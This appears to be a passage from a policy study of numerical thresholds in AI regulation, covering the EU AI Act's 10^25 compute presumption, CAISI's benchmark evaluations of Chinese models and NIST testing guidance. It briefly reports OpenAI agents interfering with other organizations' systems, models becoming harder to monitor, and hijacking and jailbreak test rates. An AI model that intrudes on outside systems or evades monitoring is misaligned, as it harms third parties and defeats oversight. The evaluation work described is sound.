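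The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of experts. It must consider criteria including the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the size or quality of the training data and the number of business users. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a model of proteins, although its training took only about 10^24 operations. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months.

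The threshold therefore determines who bears the burden of proof. A provider whose model is above it must show that the model doesn't belong in the stricter tier, while the Commission must show that a model below it does. Lawyers still disagree about exactly what each side must prove. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that a model belongs in the stricter tier only if it has high-impact capabilities and also meets the Act's separate definition of systemic risk.

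### Counting the operations

For many large language models, the guidelines allow a simple approximation. If P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in training, the number of operations is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

The 6 comes from the way such models learn. Running the model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs

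6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24

operations, which is below the line. A model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens needs about 3.8 × 10^25, nearly four times the threshold.

Providers can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they reached. Suppose 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, run for 30 days. At 40 percent of peak speed they perform 1.04 × 10^25 operations, and at 38 percent 0.98 × 10^25. The Act would presume systemic risk only in the first case, though one would not expect the two models to differ noticeably.

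The Commission accepts any estimation method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. A provider could therefore honestly report an estimate of 8 × 10^24 for a model that exceeds the threshold. The provider makes the estimate itself, though it must record its assumptions.

Much of the detail in the guidelines concerns which computation to count. If a company generates 100 samples of private training text and keeps the best ten, it must count the computation for all 100. It does not have to count failed experiments, safety testing or the generation of publicly accessible text. The Army Corps faced similar choices when it decided which benefits to include in a benefit-cost ratio, but the Commission has published its choices, so any competitor can read them.

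### Why legislators chose 10^25

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their use. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025) records that the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, added the chapter on general-purpose models. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) reports that Germany, France and Italy, under pressure from their AI companies, rejected comprehensive rules for these models in November 2023 and asked for self-regulation through a code of conduct. The Commission responded with a weaker text that kept stricter duties for the more powerful models.

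The threshold was in the compromise text by the last days of the negotiations. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), dated December 7, describes a document in which models above 10^25 operations would automatically count as systemic, while the Commission's new AI Office could designate others on qualitative grounds. The negotiators reached agreement the next day. Companies could calculate in advance whether a model would exceed the limit, but officials could still designate a model that fell below it.

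The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, later described 10^25 as an initial threshold for capturing the most advanced models and added that the models in this class might change. But according to techcom's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, the Commission also maintained that negotiators had never discussed whether the threshold would cover particular models such as GPT-4 or Gemini. It is hard to see how negotiators could have aimed at the most advanced models without having any in mind. In any case, a threshold explained this way describes the market in 2023 and does not estimate how much harm a model of that size could do.

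Experts immediately disagreed about where the threshold should be. The day after the agreement, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker (2023) called it too high because, to his knowledge, only GPT-4, possibly Gemini and one or two other models exceeded it. Jack Clark (2024), a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected. He reasoned that very few American companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, but many companies, probably including France's Mistral, had spent more than $10 million. Anthropic had an interest in the matter, but the forecast was sound.

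The legislators treated the number as provisional. They made the presumption rebuttable, allowed models below the threshold to be designated too, and required the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission was more explicit in its 2025 guidelines, calling training computation "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It was describing a second, lower threshold, which it uses to decide whether a model is general-purpose, but the higher threshold has the same weakness.

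That lower threshold also shows how much discretion goes into setting such a number. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the consultation draft, which proposed 10^22 operations, with the final guidelines, which use 10^23. The Commission had looked at how much computation it typically took to train models with about a billion parameters. It raised the threshold after dropping some of its original examples, which fell below 10^23. Academic groups and non-profit organizations had built those models for research, and the Commission decided that they didn't represent the models it wanted to regulate.

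### What the count misses

Computation measures risk only indirectly, because it roughly indicates a model's capability, which in turn roughly indicates how much harm the model could do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) concludes that computation is "only a very imperfect proxy for risk", although it supports using computation to pick out models for closer scrutiny. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) report that computation helps predict a model's overall performance across many tasks but not its performance on an individual task. Assessing the risk of cyberattacks or biological weapons requires knowing about particular abilities.

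Better algorithms further weaken the link between computation and ability. If improved methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model trained in 2026 with 5 × 10^24 operations, half the threshold, would match one trained in 2023 with 4 × 10^25. The Commission would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover models of the same ability.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, creates another gap because the guidelines exclude the computation that trained the larger model. Suppose the 405-billion-parameter model in the earlier example generates a trillion tokens of private text, and its owner adds them to the training data of the 70-billion-parameter model. Generating the text takes about 0.8 × 10^24 operations and training on it takes another 0.4 × 10^24, so the smaller model's total rises from 6.3 × 10^24 to about 7.5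 × 10^24. That is still below the threshold, even though training the larger model took 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

The count also stops too early for models that "reason" at length before they answer. The Act counts computation that improves a model before its release. A company can make the model more capable afterward by letting it use more computation on each question, but the Act doesn't count this. Erben and colleagues cite this run-time computation as one reason the relationship between training and capability has weakened. They also point to the growing use of further training after the main run, which can add considerable skill for relatively little computation. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20 percent of the computation for its R1 model on this stage. Erben and colleagues admit they would not have foreseen this change a year earlier.

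These objections all suggest that the threshold is too high. Erben and colleagues nevertheless recommended raising it to 10^26, because they wanted regulators to examine the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and 10^25 would capture too many, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), an earlier paper with the same main title, puts the growth of the largest training runs at about fourfold a year. If that rate had continued, the threshold would now have to be about 6.4 × 10^26 to keep the position it had relative to the largest runs in December 2023.

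The threshold should fall over time if the aim is to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability, and rise if the aim is to catch only the leading models. The Act's definition fits the second aim, since it compares a model with the most advanced ones, and the Commission has confirmed that it has no fixed level of capability in mind. But a model that was dangerous in 2024 does not become safe because its competitors have overtaken it. Society may learn to defend itself against an older model, as Erben and colleagues note, but counting the operations used to train the model can't show whether society has done so.

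### The case for a crude filter

Defenders of the threshold accept most of this. Heim and Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that regulators should use computation to find models that deserve attention, then decide on safeguards from evaluations and risk assessments. It is acceptable for such a filter to flag some models wrongly and miss others, as long as someone corrects the mistakes later. The Act allows corrections through rebuttal and designation, which is more than most thresholds in this field offer.

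The best argument for counting computation is that a company has to plan it before training starts, when there is no model yet to benchmark. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers typically know they will cross the threshold one to three weeks before the main training run begins. A regulator can't learn much about risk from a notification that early, but it can prepare to test the finished model.

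Training computation is also harder to game than a test score. A company can raise a benchmark score by teaching its model the answers, without making the model much more useful, but cutting training computation usually makes the model worse. The company can still try to move computation to places where the rules don't count it, for example through distillation, and Erben and colleagues warn that every definition of what counts gives companies a reason to do so.

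How hard the figure is to dispute depends on who has the records. A regulator could compare the estimate based on chips with the one based on parameters, ask cloud companies about the workload, or investigate models that perform suspiciously well for their declared size. Erben and colleagues recommend such checks but doubt that comprehensive verification is feasible without new legal powers. For now, the Commission relies heavily on what companies declare. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter in which several civil-society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers ask the EU to build the capacity to check declared computation and evaluation results.

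Some of those subject to the rules also prefer a crude number. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, supports computation "for now" because providers can readily track it. The paper argues that benchmarks offer too little legal certainty, because models soon reach the top scores and new tests keep replacing old ones. It still supports giving companies the option of a capability test. The desire for legal certainty is enough to explain this position, without assuming distrust of the Commission's experts.

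The threshold's origin only partly supports the claim that numbers substitute for trust. Three large member states were resisting the rules, and a limit that looked impersonal may have been easier for them to accept than a promise that officials would choose wisely. But no negotiator is on record giving that reason, and the deal still let officials use their own judgment. Congress took much more discretion away from its engineers when it required a benefit-cost ratio above one.

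### Evaluations without a pass mark

The computing threshold plays no further role once a model is in the stricter tier. The Act requires an evaluation that reflects the state of the art, including documented attempts to make the model misbehave, but it sets no minimum score. Providers must assess risk throughout the model's life, and the guidelines call for measures that are "effective, adequate, and proportionate to the systemic risks". This is a thick rule in Daston's sense, because someone has to decide what is adequate for each model.

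The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in some of the detail. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer writes a safety framework, identifies its model's systemic risks, and defines risk tiers and the criteria for accepting a risk. It then evaluates the model and sends the AI Office a report justifying its decision to go ahead. The Code prescribes many procedures but no pass mark like China's 90 percent. The developer chooses most of the tests and argues for its own conclusion, and officials judge whether the argument is good enough.

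Signing doesn't create a legal presumption that a provider has met its duties. Only compliance with harmonised standards, which are technical standards the EU has formally adopted, would do that, and the Parliament's research service found that by October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested any for general-purpose models. Signatories do get more favorable treatment. The Commission writes in its guidelines that they will "benefit from increased trust from the Commission and other stakeholders", while those who don't sign must explain their own methods and may face more requests for information and access. The Commission is offering its trust to companies that explain their judgment to it, whereas in Porter's cases officials who lacked trust adopted a number.

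Expert judgment may not be very accurate. The Commission acknowledges that external evaluation is still a developing field and that evaluators' methods may be inconsistent at first. Two companies could run different tests on similar models, reach different conclusions and both satisfy the Code. That would be unacceptable for a certificate, but it may be tolerable while nobody knows which tests predict harm, because developers would mostly learn how to meet a pass mark that was set too early.

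### Enforcement and the unchanged number

The duties began to apply in August 2025, although providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, test models itself, order a provider to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The unit responsible has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), which helps explain why the Commission wants a threshold to filter models.

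The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that more than 30 providers got requests, mostly companies that weren't already in informal contact with the office. The Commission did not disclose whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. In September, after OpenAI's agents interfered with other organizations' computer systems, a Commission spokesman pointed out that the EU could recall models in extreme cases. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

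In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about such incidents. According to Uuk, it asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The Commission could not answer any of these questions with more precise figures for training computation. The threshold hardly matters any more for the companies that cause the most concern, because their models are far above it.

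The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 and postponed many of its rules for high-risk AI systems, but the threshold was still 10^25 in the text as consolidated on July 27, 2026. The Commission can change the figure without new legislation, and its own research service had published the recommendation to raise it nine months before that consolidation. Criticism has had more effect on the surrounding rules. After the consultation, the Commission raised the lower threshold, and its guidelines now include detailed instructions for counting compute and arguing for an exemption.

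Officials wrote a better, judgment-based method into the same article as the 10^25 threshold, so keeping the threshold despite its known faults does not support the substitution claim. A more likely explanation is that the threshold's errors are easy to correct in principle. A provider of an outdated model can seek an exemption, and the Commission can designate a small but dangerous one. This defense depends on the Commission using its power to designate models below the threshold. If it never does, the presumption will work in practice like a fixed boundary, and developers of efficient models will have good reason to stay just under it.

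California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The model with 3.8 × 10^25 operations would therefore fall under the European presumption but outside the Californian definition. California's higher threshold is closer to what Erben and colleagues recommended, and it spares smaller developers. But the law doesn't let state officials designate a dangerous model below the threshold or let developers argue for exempting a model above it, so a mistake in setting the threshold matters more there than in Europe.

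## Published scorecards and testing guidance from the US standards institute

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the main US federal office for testing AI models. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that specializes in measurement and technical standards. Because the United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, CAISI has no pass mark or threshold to enforce. It publishes test results and advice, and other people decide whether to act on them. CAISI publishes many numbers, but some of the most important come from tests that outsiders can't see. This only partly fits Porter's account, which would lead one to expect such a body to rely on explicit numbers that outsiders can check.

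### A new name and a new task

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, whose mission was to "identify, measure, and mitigate the risks of advanced AI systems". In June 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would turn the institute into CAISI, a "pro-innovation, pro-science" center. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) quotes both descriptions and a remark by the policy analysts Giulia Torchio and Francesco Tasin that AI safety institutes "are not technically able to regulate".

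According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick charged the renamed office, CAISI, with writing guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and helping industry develop voluntary standards. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan also directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. CAISI therefore advises others on measurement while carrying out a political commission.

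### The DeepSeek evaluation

On September 30, 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Some of the 19 benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results:

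| What CAISI compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Software engineering and cyber tasks | The best US model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
| Cost | One US model cost 35 percent less on average for similar performance |
| Hijacking (malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads) | Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to obey |
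| Jailbreaking (tricks to get past a model's refusals) | DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, US models 8 percent |
| Chinese Communist Party narratives | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading ones |

The announcement gave the hijacking result only as a ratio. A model that is 12 times as likely as another to obey a hidden instruction might do so in 12 percent of cases compared with the other's 1 percent, or in 60 percent compared with 5 percent. A buyer would want to know the actual rates.

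Politicians immediately used the results. Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman from Illinois, hoped the findings would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. The hijacking tests are relevant to that bill, but 13 of the 19 benchmarks measured performance, which has little to do with whether a model is safe to use on a government device.

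In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, the software developer Eric Hartford calls CAISI's assessment of DeepSeek "industrial policy, not neutral evaluation". Hartford makes models with the refusals taken out, and has an interest in the reputation of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He complains that CAISI left out other open models such as Llama and Mistral, tested for Chinese bias but not American bias, and relied on private benchmarks that nobody can reproduce. He also accuses it of confusing the risk of using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to servers in China, with the risk of running the downloaded model on one's own computer, which does not.

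The complaint about missing comparisons is only partly right, because gpt-oss is also an open-weight model. But one American example isn't enough to tell whether weak safeguards are typical of open models or specific to Chinese ones. His point about bias is stronger, because a test built from Chinese official narratives can show that DeepSeek repeats them but can't show that American models are unbiased on American subjects.

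Keeping benchmarks private helps prevent contamination, but readers then have to take CAISI's word for the score. DeepSeek can't recalculate it the way the railroads could recalculate the Army Corps's ratio.

### Later evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI's next evaluation, in December 2025, covered a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* describes the model as only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The detailed scores are more favorable. Kimi solved 50.5 percent of the tasks in the cyber benchmark CVE-Bench, compared with 36.7 percent for the DeepSeek model, and beat GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics tests. CAISI published the scores without margins of error, but readers could still use them to correct the summary.

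In May 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) explains how it combined many benchmarks into that one figure. It borrowed a method from school testing, item response theory, which estimates the ability of each pupil and the difficulty of each question together. If θ_i is the ability of model i and δ_j the difficulty of task j, the chance that the model solves the task is

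p_ij = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − δ_j))

CAISI then puts each model's ability on a scale where a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that the DeepSeek model solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 76 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent.

The result depends heavily on which subjects count. Averaging CAISI's published scores within each of its five domains gives the following comparison:

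| Domain | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 46% | 32% |
| Software engineering | 69.5% | 59% |
| Natural sciences | 81.5% | 82% |
| Abstract reasoning | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | 93.7% | 96.3% |

On science and mathematics alone, the Chinese model would rank slightly ahead. CAISI weights every domain equally and lists only one benchmark for abstract reasoning, ARC-AGI-2, so that test apparently counts for as much as all the mathematics tests together. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the test, has said that it sees benchmarks "as both technical tools and diplomatic levers" (quoted by Abdu and Jacobs). The choice of weights affects the result, much as the choice of discount rate did for a dam, even if ARC-AGI-2 is a good test.

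The benchmarks DeepSeek chose put its model only about two months behind. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on one science test, which suggests that the two sides disagreed mainly about which tests to use. NIST adds that CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not select them by their results. This is a good rule because it stops an evaluator from dropping tests with inconvenient results. But it leaves some discretion, because CAISI already knew from 2025 that DeepSeek's earlier models trailed furthest in software engineering and cyber tasks.

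CAISI also explained that, for its cost comparison, it ruled out American models that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or charged significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 percent less to 41 percent more. The year before, one of CAISI's main findings against DeepSeek was that it cost more. An office that wanted only to supply arguments against Chinese AI would probably not have included this reversal in its key findings.

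CAISI's next report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), was more careful still. It gives a margin of error for each benchmark score, and its main conclusion is that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model when it came out. CAISI ran the mathematics tests with a prompt the developer supplied, and scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. It reported that publicly known hijacking attacks never succeeded against the model. It also said that it had run the downloaded model on its own servers and that Z.ai's online service might give different results, which at least addresses Hartford's distinction between the two.

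These changes address several of Hartford's complaints. Porter would expect an agency exposed to criticism to make such changes, but there is no evidence that the criticism prompted these. CAISI's staff may instead have improved their methods with practice.

CAISI kept one benchmark with known faults, SWE-bench Verified, and used it for both DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 although OpenAI had already abandoned it. In its note on the scores, CAISI explains why they are lower than other evaluators' but not why it kept the test. It probably did so to compare new models with old ones. CAISI has also added PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent on PortBench and Opus 4.8 60.7 percent, a much wider gap than on SWE-bench Verified.

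The margins of error also need careful reading. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 percent on ExploitBench, a test of how well models write attacks on software, with a margin of 0.9 points. Two weeks later, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put GLM-5.2 at 24 percent on the same benchmark. The difference is larger than chance would usually produce, so the two test set-ups probably differed in a way the margin did not cover.

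CAISI carried out that assessment with Britain's AI Security Institute, and the evaluators were open about its limits. They estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, which has 41 tasks, so they gave the estimate a wider range of uncertainty than those for other models. Kimi K3 also completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The evaluators concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended systems, but noted that the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

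The choice of which models to evaluate is the clearest sign of a policy aim. All five evaluations assess Chinese models, using American ones for comparison, while the federal framework for testing American frontier models remains unpublished. But in these evaluations CAISI has reported results that its political superiors would not have chosen.

### A draft guide to running benchmarks

CAISI has also tried to write down how anyone should run such tests. It released a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as voluntary and mainly for technical staff at organizations that build, buy or test AI systems. The guide has three stages:

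1. Evaluators define what they want to find out, then choose benchmarks that fit. They also consider whether developers may have trained models on the questions.
2. They design and run the test. They decide how many attempts to allow, try to make the conditions realistic and comparable across models, record their settings and look for bugs.
3. They analyze and report the results. They estimate the uncertainty, share details that allow others to check the work, and qualify their claims.

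Most of this advice is thick in Daston's sense, because the evaluator has to judge what fits the purpose and which qualifications a claim needs. The draft sets no pass mark. NIST concedes that automated benchmarks can't serve every purpose and recommends them particularly when an organization faces "constraints on time, expertise, or resources". NIST bases this recommendation on saving resources and doesn't suggest that an automatic score is more trustworthy than an expert.

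NIST took comments on its January draft until March 31, 2026. It does not seem to have finished the guide, since July guidance from an international network of government institutes still links to that draft.

### Accuracy on a test and accuracy beyond it

In February 2026 NIST published a companion report, AI 800-3, that distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider class of similar questions. Most benchmark scores leave unclear which of the two they measure. The same number may be the best estimate of both, but the uncertainty is different for each.

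Suppose a test has n questions and the model attempts each of them K times. Let W be the average variance within a question, which is high when the model sometimes gets the same question right and sometimes wrong. Let B be the variance between questions, which is high when the model nearly always solves some and nearly always fails others. The standard error of benchmark accuracy is

√[W / (nK)]

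and the standard error of generalized accuracy is

√[B / n + W / (nK)]

The extra term, B / n, is included because someone else writing a test on the same subject would have picked different questions. More attempts at the same questions can't reduce it.

For example, a model takes a test of 200 questions. It has a 90 percent chance of success on 140 of them and a 10 percent chance on the other 60. Its expected score is 66 percent, W is 0.09 and B is 0.134. The usual 95 percent margins, which are about twice the standard error, are as follows:

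| Attempts per question | Margin for these 200 questions | Margin for similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±4.2 points | ±6.6 points |
| 10 | ±1.3 points | ±5.2 points |

With ten attempts per question, another model that scored 69 percent would clearly be better at these 200 questions, but it might not be better at others like them. NIST found such pairs of models when it analyzed results from 22 models on three widely used benchmarks. It also found that a common shortcut, treating every question as a random draw, gives a valid margin of error for generalized accuracy but one too wide for benchmark accuracy.

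NIST recommends considering a further method, the generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, the log of the odds that model i answers question j correctly is

log[p_ij / (1 − p_ij)] = θ_i − δ_j, where δ_j varies normally around 0 with variance σ²

This formula has the same form as the one CAISI uses for its scorecards, but it treats the difficulties δ_j as a sample from a larger population. An evaluator can therefore use it to estimate how a model would do on questions that nobody has asked yet. It usually gives narrower margins of error for generalized accuracy, but only if its extra assumptions hold, some of which an evaluator can check.

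The method can also expose faults in a benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the difficulty ratings assigned by question writers were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. In another collection, models averaged about 83 percent both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were valid. Despite the similar averages, the models were more consistent on each table problem than on each argument, but their success varied more from one table problem to the next.

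None of this establishes construct validity. The wider class consists of questions similar to those on the test, so it contains the same omissions.

### What commenters wanted the guide to cover

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks NIST to treat reliability as a separate aim when evaluating AI agents. Reliability here means how dependably the system works, not how consistently a test measures it. The Princeton researchers evaluated 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy rose steadily.

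Two agents that both score 70 percent can differ greatly. One might solve the same 70 out of 100 tasks every time, so its owner can avoid giving it the other 30. The other might have a 70 percent chance of solving each task. If both attempt every task five times, the first will solve 70 tasks on all five attempts and the second only about 17. AI 800-3 already provides a way to tell them apart, since the first agent's variance is all between tasks and the second's is all within them.

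The Princeton University researchers wanted evaluators to run every task several times, vary the wording of the tasks, and report the worst outcomes as well as the average. An agent that occasionally deletes a company's database may be less acceptable than one that fails more often but does no harm. They also wanted claims to reflect the intended use, because 90 percent accuracy may be enough for an assistant whose work a person checks but not for a system that acts alone.

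Civil rights organizations were more concerned with who decides what to measure. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other groups signed NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). NFHA had used the draft to test whether language models steer homebuyers toward particular areas because of race. It concluded that the most consequential decisions come at the first stage, when evaluators choose an objective. An evaluator could follow every technical instruction without ever testing for discrimination.

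The groups asked NIST to call explicitly for tests of whether a model treats people differently because of a protected characteristic, and whether its answers leave some populations worse off. They wanted stricter evaluation and new benchmarks in fields such as housing, lending, employment and criminal justice. They also wanted legal and compliance staff to help set objectives, and they asked for advice on what to do when an evaluation reveals harm. NFHA reported that people who checked its raw data by hand had found invented answers and faulty prompts that automatic scoring missed.

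The changes proposed in Princeton's comment would make scores more informative about a purpose that evaluators have already chosen, but the civil rights groups wanted a say in choosing the purpose. Some of their requests, which use words such as "require" and "mandatory", go beyond what voluntary guidance can do.

### International guidance and blind tests

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. It was formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and, like CAISI, has dropped "safety" from its name. Its July 2026 *Best Practice* builds on AI 800-2 and is for outside evaluators who run existing tests. *Best Practice* asks them to define exactly what they are measuring, justify their choice of tasks and discuss how well the benchmark fits.

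It also gives an unusually direct warning that evaluators who decide to score answers automatically may drift toward measuring whatever a machine can score instead of what they care about. The network therefore advises them to check automatic scores against human judgments on a representative sample. METR did this kind of check when it compared SWE-bench with maintainers' decisions.

The guidance does not cover how to interpret results. Governments with different goals for AI policy can still agree on how to record settings and look for bugs. They have not agreed on what anyone should do in response to a result, which is the question most likely to make people distrust one another. NIST says that CAISI takes part in the network partly to promote practices that "reflect American values", an aim that other members may not share.

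NIST's newest project tests AI models on questions their developers never see. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the agency announced the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation program on July 27, 2026, and assigned it to its Technology Test and Evaluation Division. Researchers can contribute unpublished data and tasks, and developers can volunteer their models. The first tests cover models that work with both images and text, in quantum science, genomics and public safety video.

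The program should reduce contamination, but it also requires outsiders to trust NIST's choice of questions and its marking. This is closer to Porter's disciplinary objectivity than to a public rule that anyone can apply. NIST can probably attempt it because companies already accept its measurements in other fields. The agency has warned that early results from so few datasets won't predict performance everywhere, and that publishing a result doesn't mean the government endorses the product.

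### Whether evaluations borrow the authority of standards

Abdu and Jacobs argue that AI evaluations have taken over political functions from formal standards. They begin with NIST's definition of a standard as an agreed way to carry out a technical process, developed by experts and usually approved by a recognized organization. Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization have voting procedures, rules for balanced representation and ways to handle objections, and people accept their standards partly because of these procedures.

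In most industries, experts first agree on a standard, and evaluators then test whether a product meets it. Abdu and Jacobs argue that in AI the test comes first, and people treat it as if experts had already agreed on a standard. A test that one company wrote can then pass for neutral, expert and universal. The company also gains, because if its test for bias counts as a standard, its engineers begin to look like experts on discrimination.

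Abdu and Jacobs cite Senate testimony in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that testing AI was far less developed than testing cars and aircraft and asked for money to improve it. They read this as an argument for delaying regulation, but someone who sincerely wanted strict audits would also want the tests to work first.

NIST's guidance doesn't fit their argument well either. The agency calls the contents of AI 800-2 "preliminary best practices", not a standard. It asks evaluators to state an objective, estimate uncertainty and qualify claims, all of which make a score harder to oversell. The wider margins in AI 800-3 would turn some advertised leads into ties. An office interested only in acceptance would have little reason to recommend these methods. Statistical care makes the numbers more accurate whatever the motive, even if it is also a way to win authority.

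The argument fits the political use of the results much better. In his statement on the DeepSeek evaluation, Lutnick credited his department with "setting the standards", although CAISI had only run tests and no standards body had agreed on what a model should score. The consultation on AI 800-2 was also weaker than a standards procedure. Anyone could comment, but CAISI did not plan to publish the comments, and nobody outside the agency had a vote.

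Abdu and Jacobs want agreement on standards before evaluation, and they want the people AI systems affect to take part. They don't consider this a complete solution, since companies have often dominated standards bodies too. In housing, for example, legislators have already prohibited racial steering, so an evaluator can base a test on a democratically made rule. CAISI has no such rule for its comparisons with China. It can estimate that a model is eight months behind, but Congress has never decided what an eight-month lag should permit or forbid.

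## The unpublished US framework for testing frontier models

CAISI publishes its evaluations of Chinese models, but the federal government reviews the most advanced American models out of public view. In 2026 the White House ordered a classified benchmark with a classified threshold, then refused to publish even the rules under which companies submit their models. Officials may use the scores to settle disagreements between agencies or to justify a decision to their superiors, but unpublished scores can't persuade the public. Porter's account implies that officials need public numbers more as outsiders gain the leverage to challenge them, and this case offers some evidence on that.

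### Executive Order 14409 and the June withdrawals

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. The order gave the Treasury, War and Homeland Security departments 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". It also required them to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence agency, decides whether a model meets that threshold.

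The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" that will receive the model early. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, so the public could wait longer. Some news reports instead count them back from public release. The order states that nothing in its section on the framework authorizes a mandatory license.

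Ten days after the signing, and long before the benchmark was due, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed in the nonprofit's lawsuit for records of the framework, says that the bureau gave the company 90 minutes to comply. The bureau used export-control powers for the first time to control access to a model. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, but the result was a worldwide suspension. Some trusted partners, whom the government has not named, regained access to Mythos 5 first, and the bureau lifted all the controls on June 30.

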